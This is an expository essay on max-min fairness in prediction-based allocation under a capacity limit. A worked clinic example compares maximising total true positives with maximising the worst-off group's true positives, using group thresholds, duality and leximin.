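# Max-min fairness in choosing a predictor: maximising the worst-off group's true positives under a capacity limit

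## How a scarce resource is given out by prediction

Max-min fairness means dividing a scarce resource so that the worst-off party gets as much as possible. Researchers have applied it to communication networks, the siting of public facilities and the division of goods. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) applies it to decisions based on predictions. Here the parties are groups of people, the resource is places in a clinic, course or fund, and a statistical model estimates who would benefit from a place.

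HCPLive (2026) reported that diabetes prevention programmes in the United States cannot serve the more than 60% of adults who have risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Similarly, a university cannot offer every student a scholarship. A hospital or university can rank people by predicted need and work down the list until the places run out. If the model is much better at identifying the people who would benefit in one group than in another, most of the places may go to the first group, even when both groups contain the same number of such people.

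### People, places and rules

The decision-maker can see each person's features x, such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses, but nobody yet knows the person's outcome y. The outcome is 1 for a person who would benefit from the resource, called a "positive", and 0 for anyone else. Each person belongs to exactly one of the groups S₁, …, Sₘ.

An allocation rule f assigns each person a probability f(x), from 0 to 1, of receiving a place. The capacity c is the share of the population that can receive one. With 140 places for 10,000 people, c is 0.014. A rule uses the full capacity when its average over the population, E[f(x)], equals c. The average of f(x) within a group is that group's selection rate. When every place is used, the average of the selection rates, weighted by group size, equals c, so one group's rate can rise only if another's falls. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals,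 Delaney and colleagues (2024) complain that most existing tools for fair machine learning do not account for this constraint and don't let users specify the number of places.

The decision-maker must also choose from a set of permitted rules, the function class F. F may be narrow, as when a hospital insists on a short checklist or a law forbids any use of group membership, or it may include every rule based on a given score and the person's group. The best rule in a narrow class can differ considerably from the best rule in a wide one, so calling a rule optimal always means that it is optimal within F.

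Three quantities describe how a group fares:

- The base rate is the share of its members who are positives, E[y | x ∈ Sᵢ].
- The true-positive rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of its positives who receive a place, E[f(x) | y = 1, x ∈ Sᵢ].
- The true positives per member are E[f(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ], which equals the true-positive rate times the base rate.

The true-positive rate divides a group's true positives by the number of actual positives in the group, while true positives per member divides them by the size of the whole group. The two measures rank a pair of groups the same way when their base rates are equal, but can rank them in opposite orders when their base rates differ. For example, a group with a base rate of 10% and a true-positive rate of 30% has 0.03 true positives per member, while a group with a base rate of 2% and a true-positive rate of 50% has 0.01.

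The share of the population that receives a place but would not benefit is c − E[f(x)y]. With capacity fixed, each additional true positive means one fewer wasted place, so wasted places do not need to be counted separately.

### Risk scores and cutoffs

Most allocation rules of this kind use a risk score p(x), a model's estimate of the probability that a person is a positive. The score is calibrated if, in each group, people who score r turn out positive with frequency r. For example, if 200 people in any one group score 0.20, about 40 of them should be positives.

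Agreement on average is a much weaker property. According to ConsultantLive's *Machine learning model predicts type 2 diabetes risk*, one recent model predicted a mean one-year risk of 1.03%, against an observed rate of 1.01%. Those averages could still match if the model overestimated risk for one group and underestimated it for another. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found this kind of failure in a model they built to predict whether students at Virginia's community colleges would finish a course with a grade of C or better. Among students in the lowest 30% of predicted scores, 53.8% of White students and 47.2% of Black students succeeded. A college that offered tutoring by score would therefore have passed over some Black students who were at greater risk than White students who got it.

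Calibrated scores also let the decision-maker calculate the expected number of true positives in each group before any outcomes are known, by adding up the scores of the group's members who would receive places. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, for rules that use cutoffs, if the calibration error in each group is at most α, the estimate of true positives per group member is off by at most α.

Given a calibrated score, the best way to use a fixed number of places within one group is to start with the highest scores and work down. This gives each group a threshold tᵢ. Everyone in the group who scores above tᵢ receives a place, nobody below it does, and those who score exactly tᵢ receive one with probability γᵢ. If 50 places remain for 200 people with the same score, γᵢ is 0.25. This lottery among ties lets the rule fit any capacity exactly, whereas a threshold alone might give out too many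 or too few places.

A cutoff set by capacity is different from one set by a medical judgement about risk. The developers of the diabetes model just mentioned defined "high risk" as a one-year risk above 1.2%, which corresponds to the top two deciles (McNulty, 2026, *Machine learning model predicts T2D risk up to 10 years before onset*). A programme with places for only 5% of patients would need a higher cutoff, however strong the clinical case for 1.2%.

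### Information gaps

A score can be calibrated without helping to identify who is at high risk. If 2% of a group are positives, a model that gives every member a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated for that group but doesn't distinguish between its members. Two groups can therefore both have calibrated scores while the model identifies many high-risk people in one and almost none in the other. Such a difference is called an information gap.

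Bachmat and Livni Navon make the idea precise by comparing the upper ends, or tails, of the two groups' scores. Group S₁ has tail dominance over group S₂ from a level t₀ upward if, for every r ≥ t₀,

Pr[p(x) > r | x ∈ S₁] ≥ Pr[p(x) > r | x ∈ S₂].

For any score of t₀ or higher, the share of S₁ above it is at least as large as the share of S₂. A group could dominate in this way because its scores are more informative or because more of its members are positives. Equal base rates rule out the second explanation, since the average of a calibrated score within a group is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same base rate and one has the fatter upper tail, its scores must spread further from the same average, so the features must distinguish between its members better. The difference matters most when places are few. In one of Bachmat and Livni Navon's simulations, with equal-sized groups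 and places for 1% of the population, over 80% of the people above a common cutoff belonged to the group with the more widely spread scores.

People who delay seeing a doctor, or cannot afford to see one, have less in their medical records, so a model that uses only those records has less information about them. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, measured this effect with 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme that links surveys to electronic health records (EHRs). They first compared the conditions that participants reported with those in their records. Among participants who reported hypertension, the record lacked the diagnosis for 47% of those who had delayed care or had trouble paying for it, compared with 41% of those with standard access. Low-access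 participants had significantly more missing diagnoses for 29 of the 37 conditions examined.

They then trained a model on the records of 52,046 people without a diabetes diagnosis to predict who would receive one within two years. At a common cutoff, the model identified 66.4% of the new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised the figure for the group with cost problems to 69.4% and greatly reduced or eliminated the gaps, which is good evidence that missing information caused much of the difference.

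The case fits the definition imperfectly. The researchers chose their cutoff to balance the two kinds of error, without a capacity limit. They also found no significant difference between the groups in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random non-positive. The model therefore seems to have ordered people about equally well within each group but placed fewer low-access patients above the shared cutoff, and part of the reason could be that their scores were too low. Only 0.6% of the sample, roughly 300 people, had new diagnoses, so a gap of eight or nine points rests on few cases. The outcome also came from the records, which may omit diabetes for the same people whose other conditions they omit.

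In a parallel case from education, Bird and colleagues' Virginia study found that the AUC was 3% lower for Black students than for White students in the course model, and 1.5% lower in a second model that predicted degree completion. The miscalibration was more than twice as large for first-time students, who had no enrolment history at the colleges, as for returning students. Black students tended to have shorter enrolment histories, which the researchers think is part of the cause.

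Poor data on one feature need not produce a large gap between groups in a model's overall performance. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Among White participants, a reported family history of colorectal cancer was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, or essentially no association, which the researchers attribute in good part to family histories that patients did not know or clinicians did not ask about. Yet a model that included race alongside the other risk factors had a similarly modest AUC for both groups, 0.611 for Black participants and 0.613 for White participants. Including race also improved calibration by correcting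 scores that had been too low for Black participants, though it could not supply the missing family histories.

Health records omit people who did not seek care and people who could not get it, such as the uninsured, according to US Census Bureau research described in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026). A model that relies on these records does not score people who have none, so no choice of cutoff will select them.

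### A clinic with 140 places

Suppose a clinic serves 10,000 people, 5,000 in group A and 5,000 in group B, and has 140 specialist appointments to give. Each group contains 100 people who would benefit, so both base rates are 2%. Capacity is 1.4% of the population. Even a perfect predictor would leave 60 of the 200 positives without a place. The clinic has a calibrated risk score, which takes only three values in each group:

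| Group | People | Risk score | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| A | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
| A | 4,500 | about 0.002 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 0.20 | 40 |
| B | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.005 | 20 |

The model identifies the highest-risk people better in group A than in group B. Half of A's positives are among 100 people who each have a 50% chance of being positive, while nobody in B scores above 0.20. Group A therefore has tail dominance over B from 0.20 upward, but not from 0.15, because 4% of B's members score above 0.15 and only 2% of A's do. An information gap can be limited to one range of scores, and in this clinic it is at the top, where the first few places will go.

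Let F contain every rule that depends on a person's score and group. The clinic does best within each group by giving places to the highest scorers first, so it only has to choose how many of the 140 places go to group A. Suppose it arbitrarily gives 90 to A and 50 to B. Each of the 100 people in A who score 0.50 then has a 0.9 chance of a place, and the clinic can expect 45 true positives in A, which is a true-positive rate of 45% and 0.009 true positives per member. Each of the 200 people in B who score 0.20 has a 0.25 chance, and the clinic can expect 10 true positives in B, which is a rate of 10% and 0.002 per member. Across both groups, it can expect to find 55 of the 200 positives. Moving one place from A to B would reduce A's expected true positives by 0.5 and raise B's by 0.2.

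Whether that trade is worth making depends on which of four main objectives is used. The total objective maximises the number of positives found in the whole population. The max-min objective maximises the lowest group benefit. Equal-rate rules maximise the number of positives found while requiring the groups to have equal true-positive rates (equal opportunity) or equal selection rates (demographic parity). Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' benefits, weighted by group size, so that an extra true positive counts for more in a group that has few.

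## The case for finding the most true positives overall

The total objective is to choose the rule in F with capacity c that has the largest E[f(x)y]. This is the average of the groups' true positives per member, weighted by group size, so one more true positive adds the same amount whichever group it comes from. A rule that finds 58 positives in one group and none in another scores the same as one that finds 29 in each.

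The main argument for finding the most true positives overall is that a person who would benefit from an appointment matters equally whatever group they belong to. A clinic that can't help everyone should therefore help as many people as it can, which means giving each place to the person most likely to benefit. If a clinic chooses 100 times between a patient with a 20% chance of benefiting and one with a 5% chance, and always picks the second, it will help 5 people on average instead of 20. This reasoning is utilitarian, and utilitarians object to the philosopher John Rawls's priority for the worst-off on similar grounds.

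The total number of true positives also doesn't depend on how people are divided into groups. Under an objective that compares groups, splitting one group in two may change which rule is best.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) defend the related view that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences in a particular setting. They also argue that formal definitions of fairness can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

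### Why a single cutoff finds the most

Suppose a patient who scores 0.05 has a place and a patient who scores 0.20 does not. If the score is calibrated in each group, moving the place from the first patient to the second raises the expected number of true positives by 0.15, whichever groups they belong to. The clinic can keep improving its rule this way until everyone with a place scores at least as high as everyone without one. The rule then has one cutoff t for the whole population, with a lottery among people who score exactly t.

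No other rule of the same capacity can do better. As Goethals and colleagues point out, one-for-one swaps can turn any selection into any other of the same size. If we start from the single-cutoff rule's selection, each swap replaces someone at or above t with someone at or below it, so no swap can raise the total.

The same result follows from a short calculation, which also covers rules that use lotteries. Let f\* be the single-cutoff rule and f any other rule based on score and group with capacity c. Above the cutoff f\*(x) is 1, so f\*(x) − f(x) cannot be negative. Below the cutoff f\*(x) is 0, so the difference cannot be positive. For every person, therefore,

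(f\*(x) − f(x))(p(x) − t) ≥ 0.

Averaging over the population gives

E[f\*(x)p(x)] − E[f(x)p(x)] ≥ t(E[f\*(x)] − E[f(x)]).

The right-hand side is zero because both rules have capacity c. With a calibrated score, the two terms on the left are the rules' expected true positives, so f\* finds at least as many as f.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a version of this result for American judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. A positive in their setting is a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released. They first counted each detention as a harm equal to k crimes, and showed that the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least k. They then showed that fixing the number of detentions leads to the same kind of rule, because each number corresponds to exactly one value of k. Similarly,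 if the cutoff in a clinic is 0.20, one more appointment would find another 0.2 positives on average.

A clinic can use a single cutoff for all patients and still take group membership into account when it calculates their scores. In their 2023 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Asian Americans had a higher rate of diabetes than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. A 1.5% cutoff on that model's scores was equivalent to a 3% cutoff on actual risk for Asian patients and a 1% cutoff for White patients. A law that keeps group membership out of the score will usually lower the total number of true positives if membership helps to predict the outcome.

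### Why the cost of each kind of error drops out

A clinic can err by failing to give a place to a positive or by giving one to someone who would not benefit. When the number of places is fixed, the best rule does not depend on how bad each error is.

Let a be the cost of missing a positive and b the cost of a wasted place, with no cost for correct decisions. Write T for E[f(x)y] and π for the base rate of the whole population. The share of the population who are positives without a place is π − T, and the share with a wasted place is c − T, as before. The expected loss is therefore

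a(π − T) + b(c − T) = aπ + bc − (a + b)T.

Only T depends on the rule, so if at least one kind of error adds to the loss, the rule with the lowest loss has the most true positives. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove this for any function class, provided that every rule compared has capacity exactly c.

Suppose that missing a positive is ten times as bad as wasting a place at the clinic with 200 positives and 140 places. A rule that finds 55 positives has a loss of 10 × 145 + 85 = 1,535, and one that finds 58 has a loss of 1,502. If the two errors are equally bad, the losses are 230 and 224. The second rule is better in both cases.

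How bad a miss is compared with a wasted place would matter if the clinic could choose how many places to offer. In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2023 one, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derived the best cutoff for a decision-maker without a capacity limit. When correct decisions are given a value of zero, their formula reduces to b/(a + b). If a miss is ten times as bad as a wasted place, the cutoff is about 9%, and the clinic would want to see 700 people. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, and the clinic would have no reason to see more than 100. The relative harm of the two errors therefore affects how many places the clinic should offer, but not who should get the places it has decided to fill.

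This result assumes that a and b are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) give the example of a defendant who is the sole caretaker of her children, whose detention arguably does more social harm than detaining someone without children. If an appointment would save one patient's life but only reassure another, a clinic that wanted to do the most good would rank patients by expected benefit, not by probability alone.

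### The clinic's 140 places

The 100 people in group A who score 0.50 have the highest scores, so each gets a place. The 200 people in group B who score 0.20 come next, and a lottery gives each of them a one in five chance of getting one of the remaining 40 places. The clinic can expect to find 50 positives in A and 8 in B, or 58 in all. Each group contains 100 positives, so the true-positive rate is 50% in A and 8% in B.

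Moving places between the groups would not increase the total. Moving one from A to B would still lose more expected true positives than it gained, and moving one from B to A would lose 0.2 and gain only 0.1, because A's next-highest scorers are at 0.10.

The gap between the groups depends heavily on the number of places. The table shows what the same objective would do with other capacities.

| Places | Given to A | Given to B | Positives found in A | Positives found in B |
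|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 140 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 8 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 40 |
| 700 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 40 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 90 | 80 |

With 100 places or fewer, B gets none. The gap in true-positive rates falls to 10 points at 300 places, then returns to 50 points at 700, because the 400 people in A who score 0.10 come before the 800 people in B who score 0.05. A clinic that expands may therefore widen the gap for a time, even though neither group loses a place.

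### When one group's scores are more widely spread

The simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon in which one group took over 80% of the places is a larger example of the same effect. They drew both groups' risk scores from normal distributions with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.02 for the favoured group and 0.01 for the other. They then set scores below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, so that the scores could serve as probabilities.

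However, the groups in this simulation had different base rates, because raising negative scores to zero increased the average more for the group with the wider spread. The stated figures imply averages of about 0.085 and 0.070 after the adjustment, so the favoured group also had roughly a fifth more positives, which partly explains the 80% figure.

A second simulation in the same paper avoids the problem. Both groups had an average score of 0.00235 after the adjustment, but one group's variance was ten times the other's. With places for 1% of the population, maximising total true positives gave every place to the group with the higher variance. The 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues includes a similar comparison of two hypothetical populations with equal average risk, in which a single cutoff selected more people from the one with the heavier upper tail. Equal base rates therefore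 don't prevent a very unequal allocation, though the simulations can't show how often real groups differ by this much.

Defenders of the total objective can accept all this and reply that the clinic should collect better data on group B. On this view, B's positives miss out because the clinic can't tell them apart from other people in B, not because of the cutoff, and moving places to B wouldn't solve that problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the general point that more data can lower error rates while everyone still faces the same cutoff.

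*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) describes how to do this on a limited budget. Before giving out its resources, the decision-maker spends part of the budget on screening selected people. The best people to screen are those near the cutoff, since new information could move them across it. After screening, a single cutoff on the updated expected benefit is again the best rule.

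Better data would help B and could also raise the total. But it may take years to collect, and the clinic has to fill this year's appointments using the scores it has. A clinic that maximises the total also has a reason to collect data only where the extra true positives justify the expense, which might not be in the group with the worst records.

### The same standard for everyone

Supporters of a single cutoff also defend it as a form of equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress in the 2017 paper that it holds everyone to the same standard, regardless of race. With separate cutoffs, a person in one group could receive a place while someone in another group who was more likely to benefit did not. The researchers add that race-specific cutoffs would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause.

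On this view, a difference in true-positive rates is poor evidence of unfair treatment. These rates depend on everyone above the cutoff, including people far above it, so they can differ between groups even when the cutoff is the same. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. In data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a single cutoff that detained 30% of defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Equalising the two detention rates while detaining the same number of people would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%. The data included only crimes that led to an arrest, which the researchers acknowledge is an imperfect measure.

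The same paper also shows how a single standard can hide discrimination. Someone who wanted to exclude a group could discard the information that distinguishes its members. If the clinic did this to group B, all 5,000 members would score 0.02. The scores would still be calibrated and everyone would face the same cutoff, but B would get none of the 140 places. The paper compares such tactics to redlining, in which American lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood and so turned away creditworthy minority applicants. It also notes that negligence can have the same effect. A single cutoff is therefore a convincing form of equality only if the scores make good use of the available information about each group.

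Another argument for a single cutoff is that departing from it can harm every group. In the diabetes example from the 2023 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from a recommendation to screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White Americans would be given a test that wasn't worth having.

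This argument depends on there being enough tests for everyone. If a clinic is short of appointments, many people below the cutoff would benefit from one, so moving a place from A to B harms someone in A and helps someone in B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs are most acute when resources are limited. They prove that when people agree on how to rank candidates within each group, but disagree about how to weigh one group against another, every efficient rule has a cutoff for each group, and these cutoffs may differ. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise accept that policymakers with limited resources might prioritise the well-being of certain groups.

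Efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine how the clinic should divide its 140 places. If the clinic gives 100 places to A and 40 to B, it finds 50 positives in A and 8 in B. If it gives 90 to A and 50 to B, it finds 45 and 10. Neither division is better for both groups. The first helps three more people, but that justifies choosing it only if a true positive in A should count exactly as much as one in B, however few of B's positives the clinic finds.

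## The case for maximising the worst-off group's true positives

A clinic that doesn't want to count every true positive equally could start from the group it serves worst. If it gives 100 places to A and 40 to B, that group is B, where it finds 8 of 100 positives. Each place it then moves from A to B lowers the total number of true positives by 0.3 but raises B's number by 0.2. The max-min objective is to make the lower of the two groups' numbers as high as possible, so the clinic would keep moving places until the two groups have equal numbers.

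### From network links to predictions

Engineers developed max-min fairness for communication networks in the early 1980s. Jaffe (1981), in *Bottleneck Flow Control*, studied how users who share links should set their message rates, and based the ideal rates on a fair allocation of the network's resources. Gafni and Bertsekas (1984) stated the aim more simply for voice networks, as making the lowest data rate of any call as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

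*A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) gives an example of two connections that share a link with a capacity of 8 units of data. One connection can carry at most 7 units and the other at most 3. A method called water-filling raises both rates at the same pace until the smaller connection reaches its limit of 3. It then raises the other to 5, which fills the shared link.

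In this network, a unit of capacity carries the same amount of data for either connection, and the fair division still fills the shared link, so fairness doesn't reduce the total data carried. In the clinic, each place yields 0.5 positives when given to A's highest scorers and 0.2 when given to B's. The groups therefore need different numbers of places to get equal results, and moving places from one group to the other changes the total number of positives found.

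Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, applied the idea to prediction. Federated learning trains one model on data kept on many separate devices, such as phones, and the model may work well on some devices and badly on others. The researchers treated the model as a resource shared by the devices, and borrowed a formula from wireless networks to give more weight to devices with larger errors. As that extra weight grows without limit, the formula comes to depend only on the device with the largest error.

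In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) applied the same principle to groups of people. They looked for the classifier with the lowest error on its worst-off group, and argued for it especially in fields such as healthcare, where quality of service matters most.

None of this work on prediction involved a fixed number of places, and minimising a group's errors can divide places very differently from maximising its true positives. Suppose the clinic counted each missed positive and each wasted place as one error, and minimised the errors of whichever group had more. It would give about 117 places to A and 23 to B. Four out of five of B's highest scorers would not benefit from a place, so each extra place given to B adds to its errors on average. Bachmat and Livni Navon avoid this result by defining a group's benefit as the true positives it receives.

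### The definition

Their definition, published in February 2026, covers any class of rules F. With the capacity limit written in, a rule f satisfies max-min fairness if

f ∈ argmax { minᵢ E[h(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] : h ∈ F and E[h(x)] = c }.

From the inside outwards, the parts are:

- h is a candidate rule. It must belong to F and have capacity c.
- E[h(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] is the number of true positives per member that h would produce in group i.
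- minᵢ is the lowest of these figures across the groups. Changes in any other group's figure don't affect the objective unless that figure becomes the lowest.
- argmax is the set of candidates for which the lowest figure is as high as possible. It may contain more than one rule.

This is the count version. The rate version replaces true positives per member with the true-positive rate:

f ∈ argmax { minᵢ E[h(x) | y = 1, x ∈ Sᵢ] : h ∈ F and E[h(x)] = c }.

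The clinic's two groups have equal base rates, so both versions lead to the same rules. Which version to use when base rates differ is a separate question.

Neither version would be useful without the capacity limit. If the clinic could see all 10,000 people, it could set h(x) = 1 for everyone without needing a risk score, and every group would have a true-positive rate of 100%.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, noticed the same problem with false negatives, the positives that a model misses. Predicting that everybody is positive brings the worst group's false-negative rate to zero. They therefore minimised the overall error while keeping each group's false-negative rate below a chosen bound, so that false alarms also count. The clinic's capacity limit has a similar effect, because it forces the clinic to decide which people in each group are most likely to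 benefit.

### From the lowest benefit to a weighted total

The minimum is awkward to work with, because it switches from one group to another as the rule changes. The usual remedy is to add a variable z for the level that every group must reach. Let Bᵢ(f) be the benefit of group i, in either version. The problem becomes

maximise z, subject to Bᵢ(f) ≥ z for every group i, with f in F and E[f(x)] = c.

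At the solution, z equals the lowest benefit, because otherwise z could be larger. Radunović and Le Boudec use the same formulation for networks. If F contains every rule based on score and group, the benefits and the capacity constraint are linear in the probabilities f(x), so the problem is a linear programme.

Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, which approaches the same value from above. Here we can build the dual from the fact that an average is never lower than its smallest term. Choose any weights λ₁, …, λₘ that are not negative and add up to 1. For every rule f,

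minᵢ Bᵢ(f) ≤ λ₁B₁(f) + … + λₘBₘ(f) ≤ W(λ),

where W(λ) is the largest weighted average that any permitted rule can reach. Each choice of weights therefore puts a ceiling on how well the worst-off group can do. The dual problem is to find the weights with the lowest ceiling, and the duality theorem for linear programmes guarantees that this ceiling equals the max-min value:

max over f of minᵢ Bᵢ(f) = min over λ of W(λ).

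In the count version, the total objective sets these weights in advance to the groups' shares of the population, while under max-min they are determined by the solution. Martinez and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. When the class of classifiers and the measure of error are both convex, every classifier for which improving one group's result would require worsening another's is the best one for some set of group weights.

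Once we know the weights, the argument for a single cutoff applies again. Let wᵢ be group i's share of the population. In the count version, a place for a person in group i with a calibrated score of p(x) adds (λᵢ/wᵢ)p(x) to the weighted average. The clinic should therefore rank everyone by this adjusted score and work down to a common cutoff μ. In terms of the original scores, each group has its own threshold,

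tᵢ = μwᵢ/λᵢ,

with a lottery among people who score exactly tᵢ. The rate version has the same form, with wᵢ multiplied by the group's base rate. Groups with larger weights relative to their size have lower thresholds. Written out in full, the dual is to choose the weights and μ to minimise

μc + E[max(0, (λᵢ/wᵢ)p(x) − μ)],

where i is the group of the person with features x. At the solution, μ is the rate at which the lowest benefit rises as capacity grows.

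Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that group thresholds are best for a much wider range of aims. They consider a decision-maker with a goal, such as profit, and a fairness score calculated from each group's average benefit, such as the lowest average or the gap between groups. Every efficient compromise between the goal and the fairness score uses one threshold per group, whatever method produced the model. In their general setting, the best rule sometimes selects people below a threshold instead of above it. That can't help here, because within a group, selecting a person with a higher score always adds more expected true positives.

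### Solving the clinic example

The clinic can divide its 140 places using a version of water-filling. Finding one more positive takes 2 places among A's highest scorers and 5 among B's, so the clinic can find one more in each group for every 7 places. Doing this 20 times gives 40 places to A and 100 to B, and the clinic expects to find 20 positives in each group. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 20% and 0.004 true positives per member.

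The dual proves that no division does better. It takes a weighted average of the positives found in each group, with weights of 2/7 for A and 5/7 for B, in proportion to the places needed per positive. A place for someone in A who scores 0.50 adds 0.50 × 2/7 = 1/7 to this average, and a place for someone in B who scores 0.20 adds 0.20 × 5/7 = 1/7. A place for anyone else adds less, so 140 places can produce a weighted average of at most 20. No rule can therefore find more than 20 positives in each group, because its weighted average would exceed 20.

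One more place raises the worst-off group's true positives by 1/7. With 147 places, for example, the clinic could find 21 positives in each group.

The weights alone don't determine how the places are divided. All 300 people at the two thresholds have the same adjusted score, so any division of the places among them gives the same weighted average. For example, with 100 places for A and 40 for B, the clinic finds 50 and 8 positives, and the weighted average is again 20. The clinic has to set the two lotteries so that both groups reach 20 positives. Each person in A who scores 0.50 gets a place with probability 0.4, and each person in B who scores 0.20 gets one with probability 0.5.

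Diana and colleagues describe their method as a game, which shows how the weights and the lotteries are related. In each round, a regulator sets the group weights and a learner responds with the best model for them. The regulator then raises the weights of the groups with larger errors before the next round. In the clinic, if the regulator puts slightly more than 5/7 of the weight on B, the learner gives all 140 places to B and finds 28 positives in B and none in A, while at slightly less than 5/7 it goes back to giving 100 places to A and 40 to B. If the learner gives everything to B in 60% of the rounds and uses the 100/40 division in the rest, it finds an average of 20 positives per round in each group.

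The weights depend on how many places the clinic has:

| Places available | Next score to serve in A | Next score to serve in B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Gain to the minimum from one more place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 280 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| 280 to 500 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/22 |
| 500 to 1,400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/30 |

When there are more than 280 places, everyone in B who scores 0.20 already has one. Another true positive in B then takes 20 places, and B's weight rises to 10/11. A critic could object that the relative value of helping two patients should not change just because the clinic has hired another doctor. Supporters can answer that the weights only describe the trade-off between the groups at the point where the minimum is highest, and are not a judgement about how much anyone matters.

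The max-min value is also the highest recall the clinic can promise every group. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents software that sets a threshold for each group and can guarantee recall above a chosen level in every group. In the clinic, that level can't be higher than 20%. Promising 25% would take 50 places in A and 125 in B, 35 more than the clinic has.

Many people would find it hard to accept that, under this solution, someone in A with a 50% chance of benefiting is less likely to get a place than someone in B with a 20% chance. The clinic could rule this out by narrowing F to rules that never give a person with a higher score a smaller chance of a place. The best remaining rule for B is a single lottery among all 300 people who score at least 0.20. The clinic would then expect to find about 23 positives in A and 19 in B. These numbers are no longer equal, and the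 minimum is a little over one positive lower than before. So in this clinic, most of the gain to B doesn't depend on giving anyone a smaller chance of a place than a person with a lower score.

### Ties and the next-worst group

Some ties in the argmax are harmless. Whether the clinic chooses 100 of B's 200 highest scorers by lottery or in alphabetical order, the expected number of true positives is the same if the order is unrelated to their health. Other ties matter a great deal. Suppose the clinic also serves a small third group in which nobody would benefit from an appointment. In the count version, that group's benefit is zero under every rule, so the minimum is always zero. Every rule with the right capacity is then a max-min solution, even one that gives the third group as many places as possible.

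Radunović and Le Boudec regard such waste as the main problem with looking only at the minimum. In their network, the smaller connection can't go above 3, so the minimum is 3 whether the larger one carries 3 units or 5. The standard solution, which Gafni and Bertsekas used, is to raise the worst-off as far as possible, then the next worst-off without lowering the first, and so on. Economists call this leximin. In the clinic with three groups, leximin skips the group that nobody can help and finds 20 positives in each of the others. Under a leximin solution, no group can be made better off without making another worse off.

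Leximin can be solved in steps. The first step finds the highest possible minimum and fixes the groups that can't rise above it, and each later step does the same for the remaining groups. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that the result is unique when the set of achievable results is closed, bounded and convex (any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable). A clinic that can use lotteries meets the convexity condition, because it can choose between two rules at random. Without lotteries, the result may not be unique. If a clinic must use one of two checklists, and one finds 10 positives in A and 30 in B while the other finds 30 and 10, leximin ranks them equally.

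Another way to break ties is to choose the max-min rule with the best overall result, as Diana and colleagues do in *Minimax Group Fairness*. With two groups of equal size this agrees with leximin, but with three or more groups it may not. Several of the same researchers later argued against it in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), asking why anyone who cares about the most disadvantaged should stop caring once a single group's result is settled. The objection is good if concern for the worst-off was the reason for choosing max-min.

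Leximin is more fragile, however. Diana and colleagues show this with two classifiers and three groups. One classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the other has rates of very slightly more than 50%, 0% and 50%. Exact leximin allows only the first, since any use of the second would raise the highest error. But if an analyst working from a sample slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum, the analyst can choose between the two classifiers at random with equal probability, which gives error rates of about 50%, 25% and 25%. A negligible mistake about the first group's error has then raised the third group's from 0% to 25%. They therefore propose an approximate definition that allows for such mistakes. For a clinic with several groups and estimated scores, the minimum may be fairly secure while the results for the other groups are not.

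### Groups with poor records

The strongest argument for max-min is that it prevents a group from going unserved because its records are poor. With 100 places, for example, the total objective gives group B none, while under max-min the clinic would find about 14 positives in each group. Unlike the total objective, max-min guarantees every group some benefit if each group contains someone with a score above zero and F includes every rule based on score and group, because the clinic can then give some places to each group.

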